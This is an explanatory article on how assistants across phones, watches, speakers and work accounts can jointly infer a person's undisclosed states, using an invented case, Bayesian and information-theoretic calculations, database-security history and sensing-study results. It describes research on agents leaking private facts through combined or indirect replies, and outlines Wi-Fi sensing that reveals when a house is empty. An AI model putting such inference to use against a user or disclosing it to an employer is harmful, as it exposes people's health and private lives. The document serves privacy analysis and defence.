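# Cross-device inference of a user's private state by cooperating assistants

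## What assistants on several devices see and share

Cross-device inference means estimating something about a person from records that several devices or accounts made separately. A phone logs where its owner goes, a watch logs how she sleeps, and a work account logs when she answers her mail. None of these logs has an entry for depression, pregnancy or a job search, but someone with all three logs may be able to make a fair guess about such things. The subject matters more now because ordinary consumer assistants gather such records in one place and can answer questions about them in plain language. An *assistant* is a program, now usually built on a language model, that acts for a user and can read that user's data.

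An invented example helps define the other terms. Ana is having a depressive episode, and her employer does not know. For some weeks, her phone has logged fewer trips than usual, her watch has logged broken sleep, and the smart speaker in her flat has received requests at night.

A *private state* is a fact about a person that they have not disclosed, such as a mood, illness, routine or character trait. Ana's depression counts here because she has not told her employer, though she may well have told her sister. An *observation* is what one device, app or assistant records about the user, so the drop in trips is one observation and the broken sleep is another. *Fusion* is combining observations from several sources to estimate one thing, here whether Ana is depressed. It needs *linkage*, which is establishing that records from different sources concern the same person or event. Linkage is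 easy for the watch on Ana's wrist and harder for the speaker, because anyone in the flat can talk to it. If the night-time requests come from a visiting brother, adding them to Ana's sleep record makes the estimate worse. *Disclosure* is passing a conclusion to a recipient, and an assistant could estimate that Ana is depressed without doing so.

Each of the three observations about her also has an ordinary explanation. She may be working from home, the flat may be too hot, or she may be up late with a deadline. A noisy neighbour could explain both the bad sleep and the night-time requests, in which case those two observations are weaker evidence than they seem.

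### What each source records

The phone holds the most data, including the user's location and the material that Siri AI can search. Siri AI is the rebuilt version of Apple's assistant, which Apple (2026) announced in June and released in September. It can find things in messages, emails and photos, answer questions about whatever is on the screen, and reach into other companies' apps if their developers connect them to Spotlight, Apple's search index. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* says that the data Siri sends to Apple includes the names of people in Photos, alarms, reminder lists and installed apps. An alarm named after an antidepressant comes close to revealing Ana's private state even without being combined with other data. Apple files this data under a random identifier rather than the user's account, and states that it uses the data only to check and improve how well Siri and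 connected devices understand requests.

A watch records sleep, movement and workouts, and for many women the menstrual cycle. Its microphone is the newer source. Siri Recap, a feature for the Apple Watch Series 12 and Ultra 4, takes notes on the wearer's conversations through the day and turns them into short summaries. Apple sets out the path step by step:

1. The watch encrypts the sound and sends it to the paired iPhone.
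2. A sealed-off part of the iPhone's chip transcribes the speech and condenses the transcript to less than half its length.
3. Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers, which by Apple's account store none of it, write the summary and send it back.

Apple keeps no audio. The feature is off until the wearer turns it on, and she can limit it to certain hours or places. The condensing step removes content that suggests tone but keeps the topics, so a summary should not show that she sounded flat and tired, though it could well include her telling a friend that she hadn't slept for a week. Apple also designed the summaries to leave out financial data, government identity numbers, login details and language that promotes self-harm, among other things, but its list does not mention health or mood.

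Siri Recap first reached developers in early November, according to Six Colors' *Siri Recap and Live Rewind debut in watchOS beta* (2026), and reviewers soon found that it has trouble linking what it hears to the right person. Tangermann (2026), in *New Apple Watch Listens to Every Intimate Conversation*, describes two of their tests. Joseph Cox of *404 Media* sat typing in a café while his watch summarised a barista's talk with other customers, including the city where someone's girlfriend's family lived. Victoria Song of *The Verge* got summaries that treated TikTok videos on her phone as part of her own life. Apple does not train the feature on the wearer's voice, which protects privacy but, in Song's view, makes it harder for Siri to tell when the wearer is in a conversation. Two reviewers' anecdotes do not give an error rate. Still, a summary that mixes in a stranger's troubles makes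 any estimate of Ana's mood less reliable, and it puts the stranger's private state into Ana's records.

A smart speaker records the words and time of each request. A television adds what the household watches and when. Tangermann cites another Futurism report that LG televisions also recorded people without their knowledge and searched the home for other devices, even with no internet connection. A list of those devices helps with linkage because it ties a shared screen to particular phones and watches.

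Unlike all of these, the work account is under the employer's control. It holds mail, calendar entries, documents and chat messages, with the time of each, and can now also hold notes on what people said aloud. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe a Meetings plugin, in beta since September, that takes notes on a meeting, saves a personal summary with action items and then deletes the audio. An employee cannot always end the account's connections alone. OpenAI warns that when a workspace manages an app's syncing, the sync can continue for other authorised users after one person disconnects. Since 30 October, a user who wants to keep work and private life apart can switch between two accounts in the ChatGPT phone app, each with its own chats and memory.

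### How assistants pool the records

As of the end of 2026, assistants combine records from these sources in three ways: one assistant reads many apps, an assistant keeps a memory between sessions, or separate agents exchange messages.

Apple's demonstration of Siri AI in June is a harmless example of one assistant reading many apps. *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* (Sullivan, 2026) describes how a presenter asked Siri to plan a party for a World Cup match. Siri fetched the match schedule from the web, found a mention of coconut cookies in the presenter's old messages, and drafted an invitation with the recipe for a group chat. Somebody had written about the cookies to one reader for one purpose, and the draft would share that remark with a whole group. Sullivan notes that this requires deep access to mail, photos, messages and calendar, which Apple had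 spent years walling off.

OpenAI built such a separation into ChatGPT's health feature, then dropped it six months later. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) presented the feature in January as a separate space whose information and memories would "never flow back" into a user's other chats. According to *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 70% of health-related conversations among people with access had taken place outside that space, and OpenAI concluded that moving into it was an unnecessary step. With the user's permission, ChatGPT can now draw on medications, lab results, sleep and activity in any conversation, such as one about where to eat.

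In July, ChatGPT asked by default before it used connected health data. The current help page, OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, gives the default as "Allow low-risk actions". That setting is listed above "Allow read actions" on the menu, so ChatGPT presumably now reads the data without asking unless the user changes the setting. In July, OpenAI also promised to keep every conversation that used connected health data out of model training, whatever the user's settings. Now the synced records are still excluded, but the conversations can be used if the user's general model-improvement setting allows it. Because these terms change, anyone assessing a product like this should use the current help page and record the date.

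Users can also connect data other than health data. According to the October release notes, ChatGPT can now connect to iCloud mail and calendar, and its Finances feature, which reads users' financial accounts, now extends to free users in the US. A single assistant can therefore hold a person's sleep record, pharmacy payments and appointments.

Memory lets an assistant combine records over time. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the sources that memory can draw on. Users can open a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but the summary is incomplete and omits, among other things, some details from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. Deleting a chat can leave behind a memory that ChatGPT saved from it, and disconnecting an app does not affect old conversations that already used the app's content. ChatGPT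 does not create memories directly from synced health records, but it can create them from conversations about those records. For example, if Ana asks why she keeps waking at four, ChatGPT may save her question to memory even though it does not save her sleep log there.

The Siri app syncs a user's conversations across Mac, iPhone, iPad and watch, and since an update in late October Siri AI can recall what it told the user earlier, according to MacRumors' *Apple Announces When iOS 27 and Revamped 'Siri AI' Will Be Released* (2026).

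Exchanges between separate agents are the newest of the three. An agent here is an assistant that continues a task without a prompt for every step. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called dots, on 29 September. Each dot has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. According to OpenAI's launch post, *dots のご紹介* (2026), a dot learns its user's preferences and ways of thinking as they work together. A user can reach the same dot through ChatGPT, by text message, or in the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams, and *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that it carries context between these channels. On 2 December, OpenAI opened dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide and switched them on by default for Enterprise customers, according to its announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

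Employers have agents of their own. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* describes shared agents with memory and access to dozens of tools, and gives the example of one answering a colleague's question in Slack. A dot can exchange texts only with its user. But CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that dots also schedule meetings, which involves another person's calendar. As more people hand their calendars to agents, more scheduling requests will go from one agent to another without a person reading either side of the exchange.

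What assistants can see and share depends on where the user lives. ChatGPT's health feature is open only to users in the US, and Siri AI launched in the EU on Macs but not on iPhones or watches.

### Who draws the conclusion and who hears it

Ana's own assistant is best placed to work out that she is depressed, since it can read all three observations. She might be glad if it suggested seeing a doctor. ChatGPT can already send a proactive update when it detects a new trend in connected health data.

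Her employer's calendar assistant has much less information, only her work account and whatever answers her assistants give it. But it acts for the employer, so any conclusion it reaches is already available to the party she has not told.

App developers and other data collectors can receive observations about Ana without asking any assistant, so teaching her assistants discretion doesn't protect data that a collector already holds. The maker of a sleep app has records of her nights, and the maker of the speaker has the requests she makes to it. When Siri uses another company's app on her behalf, that company's terms and privacy policy apply. Even a message meant only for Ana can involve an outside firm, because OpenAI sends dots' texts through a messaging provider called Linq.

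Product design already separates what a user's own assistants infer from what they disclose. OpenAI lets ChatGPT use health data quite freely inside a conversation but adds a check before ChatGPT takes an action in another app that could disclose it. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT sends a running partner a training plan based on the user's Apple Health data. The check is whether the sharing matches what the user asked for, and ChatGPT may ask her to confirm some sensitive actions. The memory controls also treat inference and disclosure differently. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT bring a fact up less often but doesn't delete it, so ChatGPT can still draw inferences from it.

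ChatGPT may use remembered details to word a web search. For example, it may include a user's dietary preference when she is looking for a restaurant. This improves the results but also gives the search provider a hint about her diet.

Ana's trouble starts with an innocent request from her employer's calendar assistant, which asks her assistants when she is free next week. They could reply that she is sleeping badly and would rather not meet before eleven, but few people would want their employer to have that information about their health. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which defines privacy as information flowing in line with the norms of its social context, addresses why this disclosure is improper when telling her doctor the same thing would be fine. Her assistants could instead send only a list of free hours, all of them after eleven. They would then disclose no conclusion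 about her health, and may never have drawn one. But the employer's assistant could compare the list with last spring's calendar, when Ana took meetings at nine, and ask again next week to see whether the change persists.

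## Calculating what combined observations reveal

The list of free hours that Ana's assistants might send, with nothing before eleven, is some evidence about her health. Its strength depends on how many people who are not depressed would send a similar list. Suppose that 40% of depressed employees and 20% of other employees list no free hours before eleven (these figures, like all the others for Ana, are made up). The list is then twice as probable if she is depressed as if she is not. This factor of 2 is the observation's *likelihood ratio*, which is its probability if the private state holds divided by its probability if the state does not hold. A ratio of 1 is no evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against the state.

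### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 5% gives odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The rule is then a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose 5% of the people at Ana's company are depressed at any given time. This figure, the *prior*, gives the employer's assistant starting odds of 1 to 19, and the list of free hours doubles them to 2 to 19. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the two, which is 2/21, or just under 10%.

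Ana's own assistants have better evidence to work with:

| Observation | Share of depressed people who show it | Share of others who show it | Likelihood ratio | Probability of depression from this alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone: fewer trips | 60% | 20% | 3 | 14% |
| Watch: broken sleep | 60% | 15% | 4 | 17% |
| Speaker: requests at night | 45% | 15% | 3 | 14% |

No single row is convincing on its own, but if the observations are independent given the state, the ratios multiply to 3 × 4 × 3 = 36. The odds become 36 to 19, a probability of 36/55, or about 65%.

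The prior matters as much as the device data. For a condition that affects one person in a hundred, a stranger who starts from that base rate and applies the same combined ratio of 36 would reach a probability of only 27%. Ana's sister, who might have put the chance at 30% before seeing any data, would reach 94% from the same records.

Reassuring observations have ratios below 1, which lower the estimate. If the watch had shown normal sleep, its ratio would have been 40/85, or about 0.47, and the phone and watch together would have given a probability of 7%. A program that searches a person's records for warning signs and multiplies only their ratios will overestimate the probability.

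### Observations that share a cause

Independence given the state is a strong assumption. It means that among depressed people, those with broken sleep are no more likely than others to talk to their speakers at night, and that the same holds among people who are not depressed. This is hard to believe, because someone awake at 3 a.m. may well ask the speaker for the weather, whatever woke her.

Multiplying by each observation's ratio *given the observations already counted* always works. Suppose that among people with broken sleep, 60% of those who are depressed and 50% of those who aren't make requests at night. Once the watch has been counted, the speaker's ratio is only 60/50, or 1.2. The product falls from 36 to 14.4, and the probability from 65% to 43%.

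The speaker data still provides a ratio of 3 for a company that has no access to the watch. It adds little for an assistant that also has the watch data, because the speaker mostly recorded the same bad nights. Even 43% is probably too high, since people who sleep badly may also go out less, which would make the phone data overlap with the watch data too. When a language model reads all three logs and concludes that the user "seems to be struggling", its answer may not show whether it counted one bad week three times.

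### What 65% means for false accusations

A probability of 65% means that of every hundred people with records like Ana's, about 35 are not depressed. A company of 10,000 people might have 500 who are depressed. If the observations are independent and occur at the rates in the table, 81 of those 500 show all three signs, and so do about 43 of the other 9,500. An employer who acted on the pattern would be wrong about those 43 and would miss 419 of the depressed employees.

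The overlap between watch and speaker makes this worse. Anyone with bad nights tends to show both signs, which makes the full pattern more common. It appears in 108 depressed employees and about 143 others, so most people who show it are not depressed.

Someone wrongly labelled depressed may have no way to correct the record except by disclosing her medical history, which she also had a right to keep private. A guess can do harm even when its probability is well below 50%. A manager choosing between two people for a promotion might be swayed if the estimated probability that one of them is depressed rose from 5% to 43%. Ana's own assistant needs much less certainty to suggest that she see a doctor, since a wrong suggestion made only to her would do her very little harm.

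### Information present only in combination

So far each observation has carried some evidence of its own. There are also cases where every source is worthless alone and the combination settles the matter. *Mutual information* is the usual tool for describing them. It measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Let Y be the private state and X the observation. H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before observing X, measured in bits. It equals −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), summed over the possible values of Y. H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that remains after observing X. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty. If 5% of employees are depressed, there is only about 0.29 bits of uncertainty about whether a randomly chosen employee is depressed, because the answer is usually no.

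By this measure, Ana's watch supplies only about 0.04 bits, some 12% of the uncertainty. The figure is low because it is an average over everyone, and most people's watches record ordinary sleep that barely changes an already low probability. This makes it a poor measure of Ana's own exposure. In her case, the uncertainty rises from 0.29 bits at a probability of 5% to 0.93 bits at 65%, because 65% is closer to even odds. Mutual information is therefore useful for comparing sources across a population, but the probability is a better guide to the harm done to one person.

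Suppose that Ana has an appointment at a clinic that has a psychiatrist and a dermatologist, and is equally likely to be seeing either. The clinic labels the two services A and B, and tosses a coin each week to decide which gets which letter. Her work calendar has the entry "Clinic, B", and a notice in her private email gives this week's meaning of the letters. Either one alone leaves the chance that she is seeing the psychiatrist at 50%, but anyone who has both knows which of the two she is seeing.

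This is the exclusive-or, a logic gate whose output depends on whether its two inputs differ. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) uses it as the standard example. Each input alone gives 0 bits about the output, and the two together give 1 bit, which is enough to determine it completely. *Bits and Pieces* (2020) works through the same case with odds, which start at 1 to 1. In Ana's version, the calendar entry and the notice each have a likelihood ratio of 1, so multiplying them leaves the odds unchanged. But *given* the calendar entry, the notice has a ratio of either infinity or zero. Assuming independence would therefore hide the whole leak here, whereas it exaggerated what the watch and speaker reveal.

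*A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (2019) names these differences. Redundancy is information that each source provides by itself, unique information comes from only one source, and synergy is information that the sources provide only together. Information about Ana's bad nights is largely redundant between the watch and the speaker, so cutting off the speaker protects her very little. The clinic code is pure synergy, so withholding either the calendar entry or the notice protects her completely.

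### Linkage keys

The letter B in Ana's calendar is a *linkage key*, a shared value that lets someone link two records. Email addresses, phone numbers and device identifiers are the obvious keys. A time and place together can also be a linkage key. For example, a card payment at a pharmacy at 14:52 and a phone in that pharmacy at 14:50 probably belong to the same customer, even if neither record includes a name.

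A real clinic is unlikely to change its codes every week, which increases the privacy risk. If B always means psychiatry, one old notice is enough to interpret every later calendar entry. A colleague's assistant that once read such a notice could then interpret Ana's calendar without seeing her email.

Evidence is weaker when the key linking it to a person is weak. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the night-time requests came from Ana's brother, who makes them as often as a person who is not depressed and for reasons unrelated to her mood. The speaker's ratio drops from 3 to 2, because the requests would now appear in 30% of cases if she is depressed and 15% if she is not. Even if we generously assume independence, the total falls from 65% to 56%. An assistant that treats a doubtful link as certain overstates the evidence, as double counting does, and the two errors can add up.

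### From database security to assistants

Computer scientists encountered this problem decades ago in databases whose users had different security clearances. *NCSC Technical Report*, a survey by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, distinguishes two forms of it. The *inference problem* is that users can deduce secret facts from data they are allowed to see. The *aggregation problem* is that a collection of data may need more protection than any single item in it. Both can occur without a break-in, so access controls can work perfectly and still fail to protect the secret.

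Salary is an example of a sensitive link. A list of employees and a list of salaries can both be open as long as nobody can match them, so the key that connects them needs protection. An intelligence agency's telephone book is an example of a sensitive collection, because the book is classified although each entry is not. Ashby and colleagues ask what classifying the book is supposed to protect. It could be the size of the agency, the staffing of one department or the names of people with special skills, and the number of pages one could safely release differs in each case. The secret is clearer with communications outages. An attacker gains little from knowing about one or two broken circuits, but a full list may show that the whole network now depends on a single link. Motro, Marks and Jajodia (1994), in *Aggregation in Relational Databases*, likewise argued that it should be possible to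 name the specific secrets in a database and control disclosure around them.

The database researchers Denning and Morgenstern also defined a leakage score. It measures the reduction in uncertainty about a secret on a scale from 0, where the visible data reveals nothing, to 1, where it reveals everything. Ana's watch would score about 0.12. Denning and Morgenstern saw two serious drawbacks. The remaining uncertainty is difficult or impossible to calculate, and the score ignores how much work the inference takes. An encrypted message can score 1 because trying every key would eventually reveal the text, even though this would take too long to be practical. With assistants, the score fails to reflect that inference has become easier. Going through three months of someone's logs once took an analyst days, and a language model can do it in reply to one question.

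Many of these researchers assumed that an attacker reasons only from what is in the database. Ashby and colleagues thought this unrealistic, since people also use common sense and knowledge of the field that no database stores. The assumption is even less realistic for assistants, because a language model can already link sertraline to the conditions it treats and so can interpret a pharmacy receipt for the drug without a second record.

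Donald Marks proposed a partial way around this problem. When a database contains both the visible data and the secret, an analyst can check whether the first implies the second without reconstructing the reasoning that connects them. Similarly, someone assessing an assistant can test whether device records predict diagnoses among volunteers who have shared both. This accounts for general knowledge about sleep and depression, but not for what a sister or a colleague happens to know about Ana.

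Intelligence agencies developed the same idea and called it the *mosaic effect*. In the best-known court case, 27 people and organisations who had opposed the Vietnam War sued US officials, alleging that the National Security Agency had intercepted their messages. They argued that a yes or no about each plaintiff would not reveal the agency's methods. Judge Robb (1978), in *Halkin v. Helms*, called this naive. He reasoned that a foreign organisation that had written to several of the plaintiffs could compare whose messages the agency had acquired and whose it had not, to work out which circuits the agency was monitoring. Intelligence gathering, he wrote, was "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger work. The organisation could combine the yes-or-no answers with its own files, much as someone could combine the clinic's codes with its notice.

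The trouble with the mosaic argument is that people can make it about nearly any record. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, observes that the theory is uncontroversial as a fact about the world, but people usually offer it as an argument, often in disputes over withholding information. The court in *Halkin* asked only for a "reasonable danger" and owed the government great deference in judging it. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) set a stricter test, at least on paper. US agencies may classify a compilation of unclassified items only if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that the items do not reveal individually and that itself qualifies as secret. That is a good standard for privacy claims too. Anyone who objects to combining records should be able to name the fact the combination reveals and estimate how much more probable the combination makes that fact.

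The US government's current definition of the mosaic effect covers privacy as well as secrecy. *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (2025), a memorandum from OMB, the White House budget office, defines it as the risk that a data set will compromise a protected interest when someone combines it with other available information. Agencies must consider that risk before they publish data.

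The current term for this in language-model agents is *compositional leakage*, which means exposing a private state through a combination of pieces that don't reveal it individually. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) tested it by splitting sensitive facts among several agents so that no single agent could give them away. Combining the agents' outputs exposed private facts even when each agent followed standard privacy practice. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) uses "composition" only for leaks that need at least two responses, and treats a deduction from one response as plain inference. One response is often enough to reveal a private state, and *InferPriv* (2026) found that indirect cues in assistants' replies leak substantially more than explicit statements. For example, an assistant might list only late free hours, which is an indirect cue, instead of saying "Not before eleven,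 she's sleeping badly."

Whether Ana's three observations count as compositional leakage depends on the threshold chosen. With a threshold of 50%, no single device's observation reveals her depression. The three together reveal it if they are independent, but not if the speaker's observation mostly duplicates the watch's. The benchmark TOP-Bench uses three formal conditions to decide which cases count.

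### A procedure for listing sources, keys and target states

1. Name each private state to protect and the recipients who should not learn it. "Ana's depression, from her employer" is a usable entry. "Health data" is not, for the same reason that the classified telephone book was hard to make sense of.

2. List every source that each recipient or its assistant can read. Include memory, connected apps and the answers other assistants give it, as well as gaps and changes in the records. Then add what the recipient could find elsewhere. OMB tells agencies to consider public data "in any medium and from any source" and to update their inventories at least once a year. For assistants that is too slow, given that ChatGPT's rules for health data changed within months.

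3. For each pair of sources, write down the keys they share and how reliable each key is. Ten sources make 45 pairs, which a person can check, but 1,013 combinations of two or more, which a person can't. It is more practical to start at one source and follow its keys outward, looking for any chain that ends at a protected state. Database designers did something similar when they searched for a second path between two items that they had meant to keep apart. Thomas Hinke's method for this, which Ashby and colleagues describe, finds simple chains and misses more complex inferences.

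4. Look separately for records that explain other records, such as clinic notices, staff rotas and lists of product codes. They may contain nothing about the person at all. A review that scores sources one at a time will give them a ratio of 1 and pass over them.

5. Estimate a prior for each state and a likelihood ratio for each remaining observation, from studies that compare device records with diagnoses where such studies exist. Group the observations that may share a cause, and give each one after the first in a group its ratio given the others. If nobody has measured the overlap, work out both extremes. For Ana, a speaker ratio anywhere between 1.2 and 3 gives a result between 43% and 65%.

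6. Convert the result into numbers of people, right and wrong, for the population the recipient will apply it to. Repeat the calculation whenever a source, key or default setting changes, and count every answer already sent as an observation, since next week's list of free hours adds to this week's.

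## Judging how well device data predicts mood, health, schedule and character

Ana's phone, watch and speaker gave a combined likelihood ratio of 36, but that number was calculated from made-up rates. Published sensing studies report measured rates, and most of these imply much weaker evidence.

The studies share a basic design. Volunteers carry a phone or wear a watch for some weeks and answer questionnaires about themselves. Researchers train a model on part of the records, then test how well it predicts the answers in the rest. The result can depend more on who the volunteers are and how the researchers divide the records than on which sensors they use.

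### Mood and mental health

StudentLife, a 2014 Dartmouth College study, tracked 48 students for ten weeks and released its data. With so few people, a model can easily find patterns that hold only for those students. This happened in *Can Passive Sensing Replace Questionnaires for Mental Health Prediction?*, a research project that ended in April 2026. Sensing data explained 47% of the variation in depression scores among 28 people, but the result did not hold at a larger scale.

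Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *GLOBEM Dataset*, built a much larger collection, partly to test whether such models work on people other than those they were trained on. They followed students at the University of Washington for ten weeks each spring from 2018 to 2021. There were 497 students, some of whom took part in several years. An app logged each student's location, screen use, calls and nearby Bluetooth devices, and a Fitbit logged steps and sleep. The researchers took their labels from weekly and end-of-term questionnaires, counting anyone with at least mild symptoms as depressed. 40% of the end-of-term responses and 47% of the weekly ones met this low threshold.

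They then ran 18 algorithms on the data, half of them from earlier depression studies. The scores below are *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the percentage of depressed people and the percentage of other people that the model labels correctly. A model that guessed at random would score 50%.

| Data and method | Same students, later weeks | A year left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Location only | 53.6% | 49.8% |
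| Location and screen use | 55.7% | 53.6% |
| Many sensors, one model for each | 64.9% | 53.6% |
| Patterns of behaviour in context | 69.1% | 50.2% |
| Reorder, the team's own deep-learning method | 62.6% | 54.7% |

Fusion seems to help in the middle column, although the methods differ in more than their sensors. Most of that advantage disappears in the right-hand column, and the best method in the middle column does no better than guessing on data from a new year.

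The middle column comes from a test in which the model learns from the first 80% of each student's records and predicts the last 20%. Because every student appears in both parts, the model can do well by recognising the student and repeating the earlier label. With 50 days of records from each of 705 participants (a student who took part in two years counts as two), a simple classifier matched a day's data to the right participant 46% of the time, compared with about once in 700 tries by guessing. A person's routine can therefore also serve as a linkage key.

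If a model's false positive and false negative rates are equal, its balanced accuracy can be converted into a likelihood ratio. At 69.1% the ratio is 69.1/30.9, or 2.2, which would raise the 5% starting probability at Ana's company to just over 10%. At 54.7%, roughly what an employer would get from a model trained on other people, the ratio is 1.2 and the probability becomes 6%. Ana's own assistant could do better if she has told it how she felt in past months, but this advantage shrinks over time. When Xu and colleagues trained models on one year of data and tested them on the same students in another year, the best method reached 57.3%.

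The pandemic probably explains part of the drop, since daily steps fell by nearly half in the last two years of the study. But it can't explain all of the drop. *OAK-Mind* (2026) cites separate work in which GPS data predicted depression substantially less well in a large, varied sample than in a smaller group of students.

The average pattern does carry over from year to year. In all four years, students with higher depression scores slept less, unlocked their phones more at night and moved around less. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) uses the same data and also describes reduced mobility and irregular sleep as signs that persist across years. But the correlations are weak, and many students who sleep badly are not depressed. A university could use such data to see whether its students as a whole are sleeping worse this term,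 but it would learn little about any one student.

Google researchers tried to address the problem of small samples with SensorFM, a model trained on unlabelled Fitbit and Pixel Watch data from five million people (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*). Using data from a separate group of 13,985 people, they fitted a simple predictor for each of 35 traits and conditions and tested it only on people whose data had not been used to fit it.

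The measure for yes-or-no questions is the *AUC*, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random person who has the condition than to a random person who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. SensorFM reached 0.726 for mild depression. A model given only age, sex, body mass index and race reached 0.653, so much of the predictive power that seems to come from sensing would be available from those four details alone.

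Converting an AUC into a likelihood ratio takes a cut-off and an assumption about how the scores spread. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, and the cut-off wrongly flags 10% of people without the condition, then

share of cases caught = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC) − 1.28)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For mild depression this gives 33%. The likelihood ratio is 33/10, or 3.3, and a 5% starting probability becomes 15%. That is close to the ratio of 4 made up for Ana's watch, but it uses everything the watch records and not just her broken sleep.

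The same researchers tested what happens when a language model uses these predictions. Gemini wrote health summaries for 31 real people using their age and other basic details, daily watch statistics and, in some versions, either SensorFM's predictions or the people's actual diagnoses and test results. Four clinicians rated the summaries without knowing which was which. They preferred summaries with predictions to those without, and their ratings showed no significant difference between summaries based on predictions and those based on true results. This is good news for a health coach but worrying for anyone who receives an assistant's conclusion about someone else, because the predictions contained errors and the summaries based on them were still rated about as highly. The clinicians' ratings showed no agreement on whether the data justified a summary.

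Language models also make these predictors easier to build. Gemini agents wrote and tested over 30,000 candidate programs for the 35 tasks, and their best programs beat the simple predictors on 16 of the 20 yes-or-no questions. *OAK-Mind* skips training and has language-model agents infer changes in mental health directly from sensing data. *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Large Language* (2026) suggests that large models might fix the predictors' failure to carry over from one user to another. A buyer should still ask for test results from a population that the developers had never used.

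The most impressive result comes from speech. Depressed people tend to speak more slowly, with longer pauses and less variation in pitch. *IHearYou* (Länzlinger, Müller and colleagues, 2025) cites a model that detected depression with 96.49% accuracy on DAIC-WOZ, a standard set of laboratory interviews. Accuracy alone is a poor guide, because at Ana's company a program that always answers "not depressed" would be right 95% of the time. Speech at home also differs greatly from speech in a laboratory interview. Länzlinger and colleagues designed their own system for home use but tested it on existing recordings, and they warn that the microphone, language, age and sex all affect the cues.

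### Schedule, sleep and presence at home

Schedules are easier to infer because devices record much of them directly. A phone's location on most nights and most weekdays reveals its owner's home and workplace without any machine learning. Most errors come from linking the phone's movements to its owner's, for instance when someone leaves the phone at home or lends it to a child.

Sleep is the best-measured example of a routine that can be inferred from other data. Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sensor Data*, trained a model at Apple on hourly records of 27 measurements, such as steps, heart rate and walking speed, from about 162,000 people. None of the measurements was a sleep log, but the model still explained 59% of the variation in how long people slept, mainly because people don't walk about while asleep. The watch also takes two of the measurements, breathing rate and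 wrist temperature, only overnight, so their timing may reveal when the wearer is in bed. Ana could turn off sleep tracking and still reveal much about her sleep through her step count.

Adding data from the watch's pulse sensor raised this result only from 59% to 60%. The gain was larger for deep sleep, where the behaviour model alone explained 27% of the variation, the pulse model alone explained 33%, and the two together explained 38%.

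Watch data also predicts well whether someone has a job. SensorFM's AUC for "currently working" was 0.912, compared with 0.637 for predictions from age, sex, body mass index and race. By the formula above, a cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of working people as out of work would correctly flag about 74% of those who are. This could reveal a job loss that someone has kept from their family.

Taking a watch off for an hour does little to hide the wearer's daily step count. When Narayanswamy and colleagues deleted an hour of data from each day, the count fell by about 4%, and SensorFM's estimate of the missing hour brought it back to within half a percent of the original. The estimate doesn't show where the wearer went during that hour.

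Wi-Fi signals can reveal that someone is at home even if they aren't carrying a device. The signals bounce off walls, furniture and people, and the pattern of reflections changes when someone moves. Sun, Chen and Gong (2022), in *SoK*, reviewed 169 papers on this kind of sensing. In the attacks they describe, someone places a receiver outside a house, separates the reflections caused by people from the rest, and uses a model to work out what the people are doing. The most obvious use is finding out when a house is empty, but some systems can also tell the occupants apart by how they walk. Sun and colleagues rate Wi-Fi highly on effectiveness and ease of deployment. Mobile-network signals give coarser results indoors and out, although one system, LTrack, comes within 6 metres of the true position 90% of the time. That is accurate enough to place Ana at the clinic, but not to show whether she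 is in the psychiatrist's room or the dermatologist's.

An electricity meter with frequent readings gives a rougher idea of who is home, since oven or kettle use normally means somebody is there. It can't distinguish an empty flat from one where everybody is asleep, or Ana from her brother. The location of Ana's phone would settle both questions, so combining the two sources can help a lot here, even though each is simple.

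### Illness and pregnancy

Erturk and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of one source with two. They tested the model of 27 measurements, an older model of the pulse sensor's raw signal, and the two combined, all on people they had left out of training. The labels came from surveys, medical records and, for diabetes, blood tests. The first three columns of figures below are AUCs. The last two apply the formula from the depression example to the combined model, with false alarms for 10% of people without the condition.

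| Private state | Behaviour and vital signs | Pulse signal | Both | Cases caught | Probability after a flag, from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.921 | 76% | 29% |
| Diabetes | 0.765 | 0.829 | 0.828 | 52% | 22% |
| Respiratory infection | 0.749 | 0.730 | 0.763 | 39% | 17% |
| Injury | 0.680 | 0.673 | 0.688 | 28% | 13% |

Combining the pulse signal with the other data improved prediction most for pregnancy, presumably because pregnancy changes both the body and how a person moves. For diabetes, adding the other data to the pulse signal did not improve prediction. The combination predicted best for 42 of 47 diagnoses and medications, but the median gain in AUC was only 0.009. At an AUC of 0.8, a gain of that size means detecting about two more of every hundred people who have the condition.

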